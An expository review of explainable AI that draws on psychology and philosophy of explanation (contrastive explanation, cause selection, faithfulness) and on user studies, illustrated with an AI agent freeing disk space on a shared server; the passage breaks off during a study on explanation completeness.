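# How People Explain and Understand Behaviour, and What It Implies for Explaining Machines

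## What explaining a machine's behaviour involves

Explaining a machine's behaviour means giving a person information about why the machine produced a result or took an action, or about how it works in general. The machine may be a classifier, which sorts cases into categories (loan applications into "approve" and "reject", for instance), or an AI agent, which pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as using software tools or moving a robot. Methods for explaining such systems make up the field of explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) credits this fairly new name to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, but notes that a medical program of the 1970s already had a significant explanation component.

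Philosophers have argued about explanation since Aristotle, and psychologists have studied how people explain each other's behaviour for more than fifty years. Most of that research is about people explaining things to other people. How much of it holds when a machine is the one acting or explaining?

Suppose several people share a server whose disk is nearly full, and one of them tells an AI agent to free some space. The agent moves an old project's backups to cheaper storage. The user, who expected it to delete temporary files, notices that the backups are gone and asks why. A running job was using the temporary files, and the agent tends to choose reversible steps.

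### Three distinctions

The word "explanation" can mean a statement or an activity, which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2012) calls product and process in *Explanation and Abductive Inference*. The product is a proposition or judgement, usually in words, that addresses a request for an explanation. The process is the mental work of looking for one, whether or not the person finds an answer. "A running job was using the temporary files" is a product. A user who studies the disk and works out the same thing alone has gone through the process as well. Lombrozo notes that generating an explanation may affect people differently from only receiving one. This matters for machines because most of them give users finished statements.

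In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) adds a social process to the mental one. The explainer, a person or machine, passes knowledge to the explainee. This usually takes an exchange. The user of the server may well reply, "Then why didn't you wait for the job to finish?", which the agent's first statement, though true, does not answer.

A causal explanation, which describes what led to a decision, also differs from a justification. A justification, in the definition Miller adopts, explains why the decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. "Moving backups is safe, because anyone can restore them" is a sound justification even if safety played no part in the agent's choice. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, give a cruder example, a medical program that justifies its advice by citing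 the eminent physicians who contributed to the program. This may persuade users without teaching them where the program is strong or weak.

A convincing explanation may not be the true one, because explainer and explainee may want different things. Miller observes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could serve the explainer better than the true cause. Such an explanation is not faithful, meaning that it does not correctly state what produced the machine's behaviour. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells an applicant that "employment stability" counted against her when its model does not use that information. They also warn against confusing the question "Why did the system deny me credit?", which is about a model, with "Why am I not creditworthy?", which is about the applicant's life. A model can predict well from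 proxies alone, so a correct answer to one question may be a wrong answer to the other.

Finally, explanations differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single act or result, such as why the agent moved the backups that afternoon. A global explanation covers how the system works, for example that the agent checks whether a job is using a file before it considers deleting the file, and that it ranks reversible steps above irreversible ones. Mueller and colleagues stress that local and global explanations give different information, and that a person who has the global account can make better sense of single decisions. Miller deliberately concentrates on local, "everyday" explanations, arguing that users lose trust when they cannot understand particular decisions they have observed.

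### The formats that machines offer

Some explanations come from the system that made the decision. Many others come from a second program, which examines a finished model from outside and reports on it. Martens and colleagues see some irony in this, since the remedy for one piece of complex software is another. The main formats are these:

- Feature weights give each input a number for how much it pushed the result one way or the other. A rejected loan applicant might learn that income counted heavily and length of employment hardly at all. SHAP, a widely used method, computes the numbers with a formula from game theory.
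- Highlighted image regions, also known as saliency maps, mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to the way a model classified it.
- Similar examples show earlier cases that resemble the present one, such as past applicants with comparable finances and the same outcome.
- Rules state conditions and a consequence: if income is below one figure and the loan above another, reject. The system may actually run on the rules, or a second program may derive them as an approximation.
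- Counterfactuals state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. In an example from Martens and colleagues, the applicant learns that another $200 of income would have been enough for approval.
- Written reasoning is text that a language model produces on the way to an answer or an action. The server agent might write that the temporary files are in use and that the old backups are the next largest item. The text may or may not be faithful.
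- An activity log lists what an agent did, in order: the commands it ran, the files it opened or moved, and the results that came back.

Several of these formats can be applied to the same decision, and the resulting explanations may disagree. Even a single format can give different explanations of one decision. SHAP is often too slow to compute exactly, and Martens and colleagues describe how two approximate runs on the same loan decision, with different random starting points, can produce different sets of important features. Experiments are needed to find out which formats help people, but most formats began instead with a researcher's definition of what makes a feature "important" and an algorithm to calculate it.

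### How the social sciences entered

The early systems' behaviour was easier to explain because they followed rules that experts had written down. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised physicians on infections, is the standard example. Its "why" and "how" commands date from the mid-1970s, and its developers later built them into EMYCIN, a toolkit for making other expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists).

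*Methods for Generating Explanations*, first published in 1977 by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how the commands worked. When MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician can type WHY. The program then displays its current goal (finding the category of the organism), the facts it has already established, and the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence for a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up one level and shows that the category matters for identifying the organism. HOW moves down and shows the grounds for a fact. If the physician asks how the program established the result of a laboratory stain, the answer is that the physician supplied it. To produce these answers, MYCIN kept a "history tree", in effect an activity log, which recorded each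 goal it had pursued and each rule that had succeeded or failed.

MYCIN's answers were faithful, since it translated into English the rules it was running, but they still disappointed people. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from a 1984 book on the project, describes what the group found when it reviewed examples of poor answers in 1979 and 1980. MYCIN could print a rule but contained no information about why the rule held, so a student learned little from it. The program did not take earlier questions into account. A simple question could also mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. These faults concerned the person asking, not the program's record of its own reasoning. In 1980 an educational psychologist, Randy Teach, joined the project and began an experiment on how physicians explain their reasoning to one another.

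Interest then faded along with expert systems. Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "explainability winter". Machine learning revived the subject, but the new models contained no hand-written rules to translate, so even an answer like MYCIN's became hard to produce.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, complained that the experts who build complex models were deciding what counts as a good explanation by their own intuitions. They called this "inmates running the asylum", a phrase borrowed from the software designer Alan Cooper, and the field has repeated the complaint ever since. As evidence they took the reading list of a 2017 workshop, to which researchers in the field had sent papers. Among the 17 on-topic papers, they counted four that cited relevant social science, one that built a model on it, and four that had data from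 behavioural studies with people. This is thin evidence, as Miller and colleagues admit, and they add that scoring low on these measures did not make a paper bad. One paper that cited no social science had run its own series of experiments with people.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, asked the same question of a far larger sample. (They also report that none of the papers in the 2017 scan had any empirical testing, but the table in the original contradicts this.) They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a bibliographic database, of which 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" in their titles or abstracts. They read those 253 and found that 128 had tested a method with people. That is 0.7 per cent of the total, but the figure is almost certainly too low. The search would miss papers that mention their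 experiment only in the body, and its terms did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of test. Suh and colleagues argue that even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 7 per cent. The quality of the tests is perhaps more telling than the count, since many of those they read amounted to asking participants whether they found the output explainable, yes or no.

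Miller's survey, published in a journal in 2019, aimed to provide what the developers lacked. He reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four findings from them.

1. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the alternative unsaid.
2. People do not expect the complete cause of an event, and pick one or two causes in ways that certain biases influence.
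3. Citing a cause explains better than citing a probability or a statistical pattern.
4. Explaining is a social act, in which the explainer fits what to say to what the explainee seems to believe.

To apply these findings about people to machines, Miller relies on Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle's argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. The argument may well be right about what people expect, but experiments with machines are needed to establish whether explanations that meet this expectation help people use the machines well.

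A parallel research programme formed around Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller, who worked within the DARPA project. Klein was known for research on how experienced people, such as fire commanders, make decisions on the job, and the group similarly studied how people explain things to each other and to themselves outside the laboratory. In *Explaining explanation, part 2*, Hoffman, Mueller and Klein (2017) surveyed the empirical research and stressed that causal reasoning takes many forms and serves many purposes, contrary to what they call the "myths" behind much philosophy, psychology and computing.

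The long review by Mueller and colleagues comes from the same programme. Miller focuses on what makes a good answer to a question about one event, while they focus on how a person builds up a working picture of a system. They treat explaining as a form of exploration in which person and machine adapt to each other, so they recommend measuring how well the two perform together as well as how each performs alone. They also predict that builders of the newest systems will have to relearn what the builders of expert systems learned in the 1980s, including the need to keep track of what a user already knows.

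### The question of timing

MYCIN's developers had already divided its explanation facility by time. One part answered questions about the program's reasoning during a consultation. The other answered a wider range of questions and remained available after the program had printed its results. Scott and colleagues noted that if a program ran without dialogue, the user could not ask questions until it had finished, unless it had been built to allow interruptions. The physician usually had to ask, but MYCIN occasionally printed an intermediate conclusion without being asked.

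A late explanation does limited harm when a program only advises a physician, because the physician still decides what to do. An agent makes changes itself, and may do so for hours. In the server example, the user asks for an explanation after the agent has moved the backups.

An on-demand explanation is one a system gives when a person asks, usually after the event. Continuous shared awareness is a person's up-to-date understanding of an agent's goal, progress and next steps while the agent works.

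The idea of shared awareness draws heavily from research on human teams. Mueller and colleagues reproduce ten rules that Klein and others derived from this research for machines that work alongside people. One is that an agent must signal its status and intentions to its teammates. Another is that it must help to limit the effort spent on coordination. In the server example, these two rules conflict. If the agent had briefly told the user that the temporary files were in use and that it would move the old backups instead, the user could have objected in time or decided to wait for the job. But the agent may take dozens of steps in an afternoon, nearly all of them harmless, and a user who has to read a notice about each one may save little time by delegating the work.

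## Contrast: the unstated alternative in a why-question

According to a well-known story, a journalist asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. The journalist presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of leaving them alone, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller traces the philosophical use of this story to Alan Garfinkel, who argued in 1981 that people explain a state of affairs relative to a set of alternatives. Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, uses "fact" for what happened and "foil" for the alternative the asker had in mind. People often leave the foil unsaid, so the listener has to work it out.

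A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between the fact and the foil. Changing the foil therefore usually changes the explanation, even though the fact stays the same. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa gives the example of Jane, who did well in chemistry. The reason she did well and John did not is unlikely to be the reason she did better in chemistry than in biology.

The user of the shared server, who finds the backups gone and asks "Why did you move the backups?", could have any of these foils in mind:

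| The question in full | An answer that fits |
|---|---|
| Why did you move the backups instead of deleting the temporary files? | A running job was using the temporary files, and nothing was using the backups. |
| Why did you move the backups instead of deleting them? | Moving them is reversible and deleting them is not. |
| Why did you move the backups instead of leaving the disk as it was? | The disk was nearly full, and you asked for space. |

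All three answers are true and could be faithful. But the user expected the agent to delete the temporary files, so only the answer about the running job helps. If the agent replied that the disk was nearly full, it would be telling the user something they knew before they gave the order.

### The difference condition

Every event has many causes, and most of them are poor explanations. Lipton notes in *Making a Difference* that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but that normally only the spark explains it. A foil helps separate the causes that explain an event from those that don't. If someone asks why this barn burned down and the one next to it did not, oxygen cannot be the answer, because both barns had it.

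Lipton stated the principle in 1990 as the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, meaning the events that led to Q not happening. In the server example, the agent moved the backups partly because they were idle, and the temporary files were not idle.

David Lewis had proposed a slightly different test in 1986. He suggested citing an event in the history of P that would have played no part in the history of Q, if Q had happened. For example, he said that he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would have played no part in a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne. Lipton's condition excludes the Monash invitation in this case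 because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart.

The condition depends on judging which events are counterparts, and a program needs an exact rule for this. Miller uses structural causal models to provide one. These models consist of variables and functions that calculate one variable's value from the values of others. To test whether a variable was a cause, one overrides its value and recalculates the rest. In such a model, a counterpart is the same variable with a different value.

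In Miller's definition, a contrastive cause of a fact and a foil is a pair, written (X = x, X = x′), where X stands for one or more variables. The pair must meet five conditions:

1. X = x is at least part of what caused the fact.
2. The foil did not happen.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = x′ is at least part of what causes the foil.
4. The two halves of the pair have no value in common. This is the difference condition.
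5. The pair includes every difference that satisfies the other conditions.

Miller's example is a program that classifies pictures of small creatures by their features. Two of its categories look like this:

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program chose "bee" partly because the creature has six legs, and it would not have chosen "bee" for a creature with eight. A plain explanation could therefore cite all five features. If the user asks why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly", the contrastive cause includes only the two features that differ. The creature has a stinger and four wings, while a fly would have no stinger and two wings.

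Miller then defines a contrastive explanation relative to what the explainee already knows, so it must include something the explainee was unsure of. He builds on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of plain explanation. A later paper, *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023), identifies the use of pairs as the main difference between the two definitions and proposes changes to Miller's.

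### Does every why-question have a foil?

Some philosophers hold that all explanation is contrastive. Khalifa calls himself a "card-carrying explanatory contrastivist" and urges his readers to adopt the view. If they are right, a machine that answers a plain "why?" always answers relative to some foil, even if its designers never considered which one.

Dennis Temple objected in 1988 that the contrast is only a manner of speaking. A person who asks why P happened rather than Q assumes that P happened and Q did not. According to Temple, the person just wants an explanation of these two facts together, "P and not-Q", which an ordinary theory of explanation can provide. The server example gives this view some appeal, since the running job mainly explains why the agent did not delete the temporary files.

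Lipton replied that explaining both facts would take far more than the asker wants. One would have to explain why the barn burned down, including the role of oxygen, and why barns usually do not. A person can even answer the contrastive question without being able to explain either fact, as *Contrastive Explanation* shows with the picture classifier. Someone who knows only the number of wings cannot give the full cause of the classification "bee", which depends on five features, but can still correctly say that the program classified the picture as "bee" rather than "fly" because it counted four wings instead of two.

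Lipton also pointed out that fact and foil need not exclude each other. In a standard example, Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not, though both could have. Only a few people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so Smith's syphilis hardly explains why he did. But if Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains very well why he developed paresis rather than Jones.

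This reply defends contrastive questions as a separate kind and leaves room for plain ones. *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions* argues against Lipton that every why-question is contrastive, because a person with no particular foil in mind is asking why P happened rather than not happening. With that default foil, Temple's formula becomes "P and not not-P", which is logically equivalent to P. The universal claim still holds, but "rather than not" gives an explainer little help in choosing which causes to cite.

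Experiments give some support to the more modest claim that people contrast without being asked to. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) describes a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which people had to explain why an item belonged to a category. Their explanations implicitly referred to an alternative category, which also affected how well they learned. Whether people always contrast matters less to the designer of a machine than the fact that a true answer can fail to address the asker's foil when they have a specific one in mind.

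### Contrastive and counterfactual

Contrastive questions are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones because both mention something that did not happen. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) defines a contrastive question as one that asks why the agent did one thing rather than a possible alternative, and a counterfactual question as a hypothetical about something the agent did not do. For example, "Why did you move the backups instead of deleting the temporary files?" is contrastive, while "What would you have done if the job had already finished?" is counterfactual.

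The terms are not settled. Miller calls questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" counterfactual, because the foil is hypothetical. He distinguishes them from bi-factual questions, in which both events happened, such as "Why did you move the backups today, when last week you deleted the temporary files?" *Contrastive Explanation* cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which some users wanted such comparisons. They were intensive-care clinicians using a diagnostic program, and they wanted to see past patients with similar complaints but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

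The answers differ as well. To find a counterfactual explanation, such as the loan applicant's missing $200 of income, a program searches for the input x′ closest to the actual input x and for which the model f gives the desired outcome f(x′). It then reports the difference between x and x′. The result depends on how "closest" is defined. If the program treats a small change in the size of the loan as closer than a small change in income, the same applicant will get different advice.

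Sandra Wachter and colleagues made the best-known proposal for this format in 2017. They argued, as Miller summarises it, that such explanations can give people enough to understand and contest a decision without explaining the mechanism behind it. A company can therefore use them while keeping its model secret, and they also work for models that nobody can interpret. The person learns one change that would have been enough to alter the decision, which may be just what they need if they plan to apply again, but not how the model weighted everything else.

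The two formats differ little for a loan decision. There are only two outcomes, so when someone asks why the bank rejected them, the foil is approval. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, note that the distinction is less clear in such cases but real when there are many possible outcomes. Programs commonly choose the other outcome that would require the least change as the foil. If a program identifies a bird as a crow, it might choose "raven" as the foil when the user was thinking of a magpie.

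Miller also complains that most programs said to answer "why not?" questions produce counterfactuals but never state the difference between the fact and the foil. He grants that stating it may be trivial for the algorithm, but he thinks it matters for people's understanding and needs testing with users.

### Filtering an explanation by its foil

Winikoff's method produces the difference directly. It works for BDI agents, which are programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions, the same kinds of reasons people give for their own actions. Each agent contains a tree with the main goal at the top, the possible ways of achieving it branching off below, and single actions at the ends of the branches. To explain an action, a second program collects the relevant goals, beliefs and preferences along the path from the top of the tree to that action.

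In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has free coffee of low quality, but the agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. A colleague called Ann has better coffee in her office, if she is in. A shop sells good coffee at a high price. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full explanation has six factors. If the person adds "instead of a colleague's card", two remain:

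| Factor in the full explanation | Kept with the foil "a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|
| The agent wanted coffee from the kitchen | no |
| A staff card was available | no |
| Ann was not in her office | no |
| The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | no |
| The agent had its own card | yes |
| The agent preferred using its own card to using a colleague's | yes |

The method uses the foil as a filter. It finds the lowest point in the tree where the paths to the fact and the foil divide, which here is the choice between two cards. Everything above that point applies to both, so the program removes it. Either card would have led to kitchen coffee, and Ann's absence mattered only to the earlier choice of where to go. The program also removes the conditions for any earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about one of those actions if it had surprised them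 first.

When the person names no foil, the program checks every alternative that was possible at the relevant choices and keeps any factor that matters to at least one of them. This avoids leaving out the factor the person wanted, but it shortens the explanation less than a named foil would.

To measure the saving, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. The median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same size once the full explanation exceeded about ten factors. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, report a similar gain for whole plans. Given a vague order such as "bring me a drink", their robot can work out a plan for each of two drinks and then describe only how the plans differ in cost, duration or number of steps. Its explanations used less information than those of an earlier method that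 did not focus on the differences.

Both methods require a program's goals or plans to be written in a form that another program can compare. A language-model agent usually has no such representation. It can write a contrastive answer on request, but these methods don't guarantee that the answer is faithful.

### Whether people are better off with a contrast

Winikoff also tested his explanations on people. He showed participants descriptions of a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group read full explanations of what the system had done, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. He received 161 responses and analysed 104.

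Participants who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who read full ones, but they did not rate the explanations as better or as closer to the right level of detail. They felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios, and one result of that strength in six tests could well be chance. When Winikoff let all participants compare the two kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

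However, neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people given a full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

His result on trust needs some caution. He removed 27 participants because their answers to a short and a longer set of questions about trust did not agree, so the exclusions depend on what he wanted to measure. Both systems also deserved trust, so the study cannot show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice one that did not.

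Winikoff cites contrary evidence on understanding from an experiment on self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. People who received contrastive explanations understood the vehicle no better than people who received plain answers to "why?", but they were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or a near miss. This fits the theory fairly well. Assigning blame requires comparing what a driver did with what the driver should have done, which is a contrast. Understanding how a vehicle behaves in general may require the information that a contrast filters out.

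A contrastive explanation can also fail by answering a question that few people had, as may have happened in one of the pancake scenarios. The explanation accurately told participants why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, since this was equally true of both methods. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff thinks that many of them had probably never considered throwing.

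### Working out the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg compared three ways a listener might work out which foil someone has in mind. The listener might choose the event that seemed most likely beforehand, the event most similar to what happened, or the event that seems, in hindsight, most likely to have happened instead.

They wrote 15 short stories, which were three versions each of five scenarios, and recruited 200 people in four groups. One group of 51 read a why-question about each story and chose what the asker meant from three options. The other groups never saw the why-question. They read the same stories and said what could happen next, what was closest to what had happened, or what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg then calculated how closely each group's answers matched the chosen foils, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

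| What the group judged | Correlation with the chosen foils |
|---|---|
| What could happen next | .58 |
| What is closest to what happened | .62 |
| What could have happened instead | .82 |

In one story, Frank would like cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. A reader may well expect Frank to do something, but then Sally opens the window. This event changes what seems to have been possible, and the natural alternative is now that Sally could have turned on the air conditioning.

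The three judgements overlap a good deal. Answers about what could happen next and what could have happened instead correlated at .86, which makes it hard to separate their influence. But a second analysis also favoured hindsight, and there the judgements of what could happen next predicted the foils worse than a model that treated all three options as equally likely. The participants also chose from only three given options, whereas a real listener has to think of the foil unaided.

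Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. Random guessing among the three options would give about 5. Even the two better models distributed their answers differently from people, and the difference was larger than that between two halves of the participants. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning in writing first, and all four date from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may well do better. For now, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask a chatbot a why-question may need to state the foil. In speech, stress can help convey it. "Why did *Sally* open the window?" suggests that someone else might have opened it, but a typed question usually lacks that cue.

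A machine could also predict the foil from the mistakes people tend to make. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 628 participants, who had to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. To predict what people would choose, the researchers trained a model on the choices of laypeople who had no help. One fictional person, Natalie, was 62, got little exercise, and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI system recommended pilates. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive version first told the participant that many people would choose resistance training, then explained that pilates does more for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle.

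Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without help, then another five alone. The final five measured what they had learned, adjusted for how well they had done at the start. The "foil after" group chose first, so the system could use each person's own choice as the foil.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct answers in the final tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
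| Contrast with a random foil | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice ("foil after") | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% |

Participants learned significantly more from explanations with the predicted foil than from one-sided ones, and were about as accurate during the 14 tasks. The predicted foil's advantage over a random foil fell just short of significance, which leaves some doubt about how much a good prediction adds. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a fairly reasonable choice for the person described, and so made a tolerable foil. Using participants' own choices as foils worked no better than using predicted ones, which is more surprising because the system then knew the foil for certain. Participants who chose first also felt less competent and less free in their decisions than those who saw the contrast first, perhaps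 because the system corrected them after they had chosen.

The researchers used one task and a simulated AI system, and they tested learning only at the end of the same session. Their result is still stronger evidence than a trust rating, because participants had to use what they had learned without help.

The contrast did not protect people from the system's errors. The simulated system was wrong in four of the 14 tasks, and participants followed its wrong advice 58 per cent of the time, whether they saw the predicted contrast or the one-sided explanation. The design may have contributed to this, because the predicted foil was also wrong whenever the recommendation was, so participants were comparing two poor options. But people who had first chosen for themselves followed wrong advice about as often (59 per cent), although earlier studies had found that deciding first makes people more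 resistant to it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument aimed at a person's own choice is more persuasive, even when the machine is wrong.

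## Selection: which causes people cite and which they leave out

A foil shortens the list of causes worth mentioning, but several often remain, and people rarely give them all. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs in which a man called Mr Jones dies when a truck hits his car. Miller reports that another psychologist, Denis Hilton, drew a diagram of what led to the accident, with more than 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant.

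A complete explanation would never end, because every cause has causes of its own. *How people detect incomplete explanations* starts from this point and notes that people still rate some explanations as more complete than others.

An explainer therefore has to leave things out, and Hilton distinguishes two ways of doing so. Discounting means deciding that something probably wasn't a cause because another cause accounts for the event. Backgrounding means leaving out a real cause because it isn't relevant to the question. Investigators of a barn fire discount lightning once they find a dropped cigarette. They background the oxygen, which the fire needed but which is present in every barn.

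### The criteria people use

Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed that people cite abnormal conditions. Faulty seals therefore seem to explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 better than oxygen, which is present at every launch.

Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with Mr Jones supports this and adds a related criterion, how easily people can imagine a cause having been different. In one version, he drove home by an unusual route, and in another he took his normal route but left early. Participants imagined that they belonged to his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to change whichever detail was unusual in their version, though this was not simply the least probable event in the story. When participants took the side of the truck driver's family instead, more of them changed something the driver had done, so what seems easy to change depends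 partly on whom a person is thinking about.

People also favour causes that someone intended or could control. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues gave participants a story about Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious. She later dies. Three of the four causes of his delay were outside his control, such as heavy traffic, and the fourth was his decision to stop at a bar. When participants imagined how events could have gone differently, they overwhelmingly changed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne used a similar story with several deliberate stops. People were more likely to name a stop as the cause if it was inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger, than if it was a visit to the man's parents.

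Necessity is another criterion. If either of two mutations can lengthen a beetle's wings, but only at certain temperatures, Lipton holds that the temperature explains the long wings better than the mutation the beetle happens to have. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined degrees of necessity. In their definition, the responsibility of a cause is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Suppose the agent on the shared server keeps the temporary files because a job is using them. With one such job, N is 0 and the job's responsibility is 1. With two jobs, one would have to end before the other mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested the formula on teams that counted triangles and won or lost on their combined accuracy. It was better at predicting how much responsibility participants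 assigned to each player than two simpler models, including one that used only how far off each player's count was.

Some philosophers add that a cause should be sufficient, meaning that it produces the effect without help, and robust, meaning that it would still produce the effect if other conditions were somewhat different.

People like simple, broad explanations. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016) describes an experiment by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall about a woman called Cheryl, who has nausea, weight gain and fatigue. Her symptoms could have three separate causes (she has a stomach virus, has stopped exercising and has glandular fever), or she could be pregnant. Participants strongly preferred pregnancy, which explains all three symptoms. But this preference could reflect sound statistical reasoning, since three rare events seldom coincide.

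Lombrozo's own experiments, published in 2007, separated the effects of simplicity and probability. She gave participants a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from two separate ones, and told them how common each disease was. When both explanations were equally likely, most people chose the single disease. A majority chose two diseases only once that explanation was ten times as likely. But when Lombrozo stated the probability of each explanation outright, people chose the more likely one. The preference for simplicity seems to matter mainly when the probabilities are uncertain, as they usually are outside a laboratory. It can also distort memory, since people who chose the single disease when it was unlikely later tended to overstate how common it had been.

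### The criteria applied to the server

The agent's decision to move the backups had at least these causes:

- The disk was nearly full.
- The user told the agent to free some space.
- A running job was using the temporary files.
- The backups were large, and nothing was using them.
- The cheaper storage had room.
- The agent prefers reversible steps.
- The agent's account had permission to move any user's files.

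The criteria favour different items on this list:

| Criterion | Cause that fits it best |
|---|---|
| Abnormality | The running job, if the temporary files are usually idle |
| Ease of imagining otherwise | The same job, or the user's order, if the user thinks "if only I had told it which files to delete" |
| Intention and control | The user's order, or the agent's preference, if people treat an agent's choices as deliberate |
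| Necessity | The nearly full disk, without which nobody would have asked for space |
| Simplicity and breadth | The agent's preference for reversible steps, which explains why it deleted nothing at all |

A designer therefore can't just tell a machine to select causes "as people do", because these criteria favour different causes even in a small case. The user's foil (deleting the temporary files) helps in choosing between them here, since it also favours the running job. None of the criteria favours the agent's permission to move any user's files.

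### Causes and probabilities

Miller's claim that causes explain better than probabilities also concerns selection. If someone draws a red ball from a bag and asks why it is red, "all the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer, and "someone painted it" is a better one. Likewise, a student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students scored about the same. If the server agent replied that it chooses reversible steps in 95 per cent of cases, the user could reasonably ask why.

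Miller regards truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Investigators were certain that there was oxygen around the Challenger and only fairly confident about the seals, yet the seals explained more. Statistics can also be the right answer to a slightly different question. For example, "All the balls are red" explains quite well why a red ball came out of the bag.

Miller's claim is about what satisfies a person who asks why something happened. It doesn't imply that a machine should hide its confidence, because someone deciding whether to follow its advice is asking a different question. Miller supports the claim largely with examples like these, so it is better established as an account of why some answers sound odd than as a rule for what a machine should display.

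### When people want more

Most experiments on simplicity use short, invented cases. Zemla and colleagues instead used real explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", an internet forum where people ask for plain answers to difficult questions. They took three explanations for each of eight questions on subjects such as history and public health, and 235 people each rated one. Explanations that cited more independent causes received higher ratings, with a correlation of .64.

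The forum's explanations differed in many other ways, so Zemla and colleagues ran a second experiment with 90 people and six questions. For each question, participants read one of two explanations or both joined together. On average, the joined version scored higher than the single ones for all six questions, even when it contained more causes than people had said a good answer needed. Overall, 75 of the 90 participants preferred joined explanations.

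A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the finding about Cheryl. Cheryl's readers had to work out which causes were real, while the forum's readers probably took the causes for granted and judged how fully they accounted for the event. Zemla and colleagues suggest that extra causes make an outcome seem inevitable. Ulrike Hahn adds in the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* that people also use explanations to persuade, and that several arguments may make a stronger case than one. That persuasive use is also a reason for caution. One of the explanations said that China's population was growing partly because of a falling death rate, when the rate had risen slightly.

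Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested how much a machine should explain. They built a song recommender and gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight recommendations each. The explanations, given on paper, varied in soundness, which is how truthfully each part describes the system, and completeness, which is how much of the system the explanation covers. The program used 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees, while the least sound replaced them with a single test on one feature. The most complete explanations added an overview of the whole process and showed more of the listeners with similar taste whose habits the program had used.

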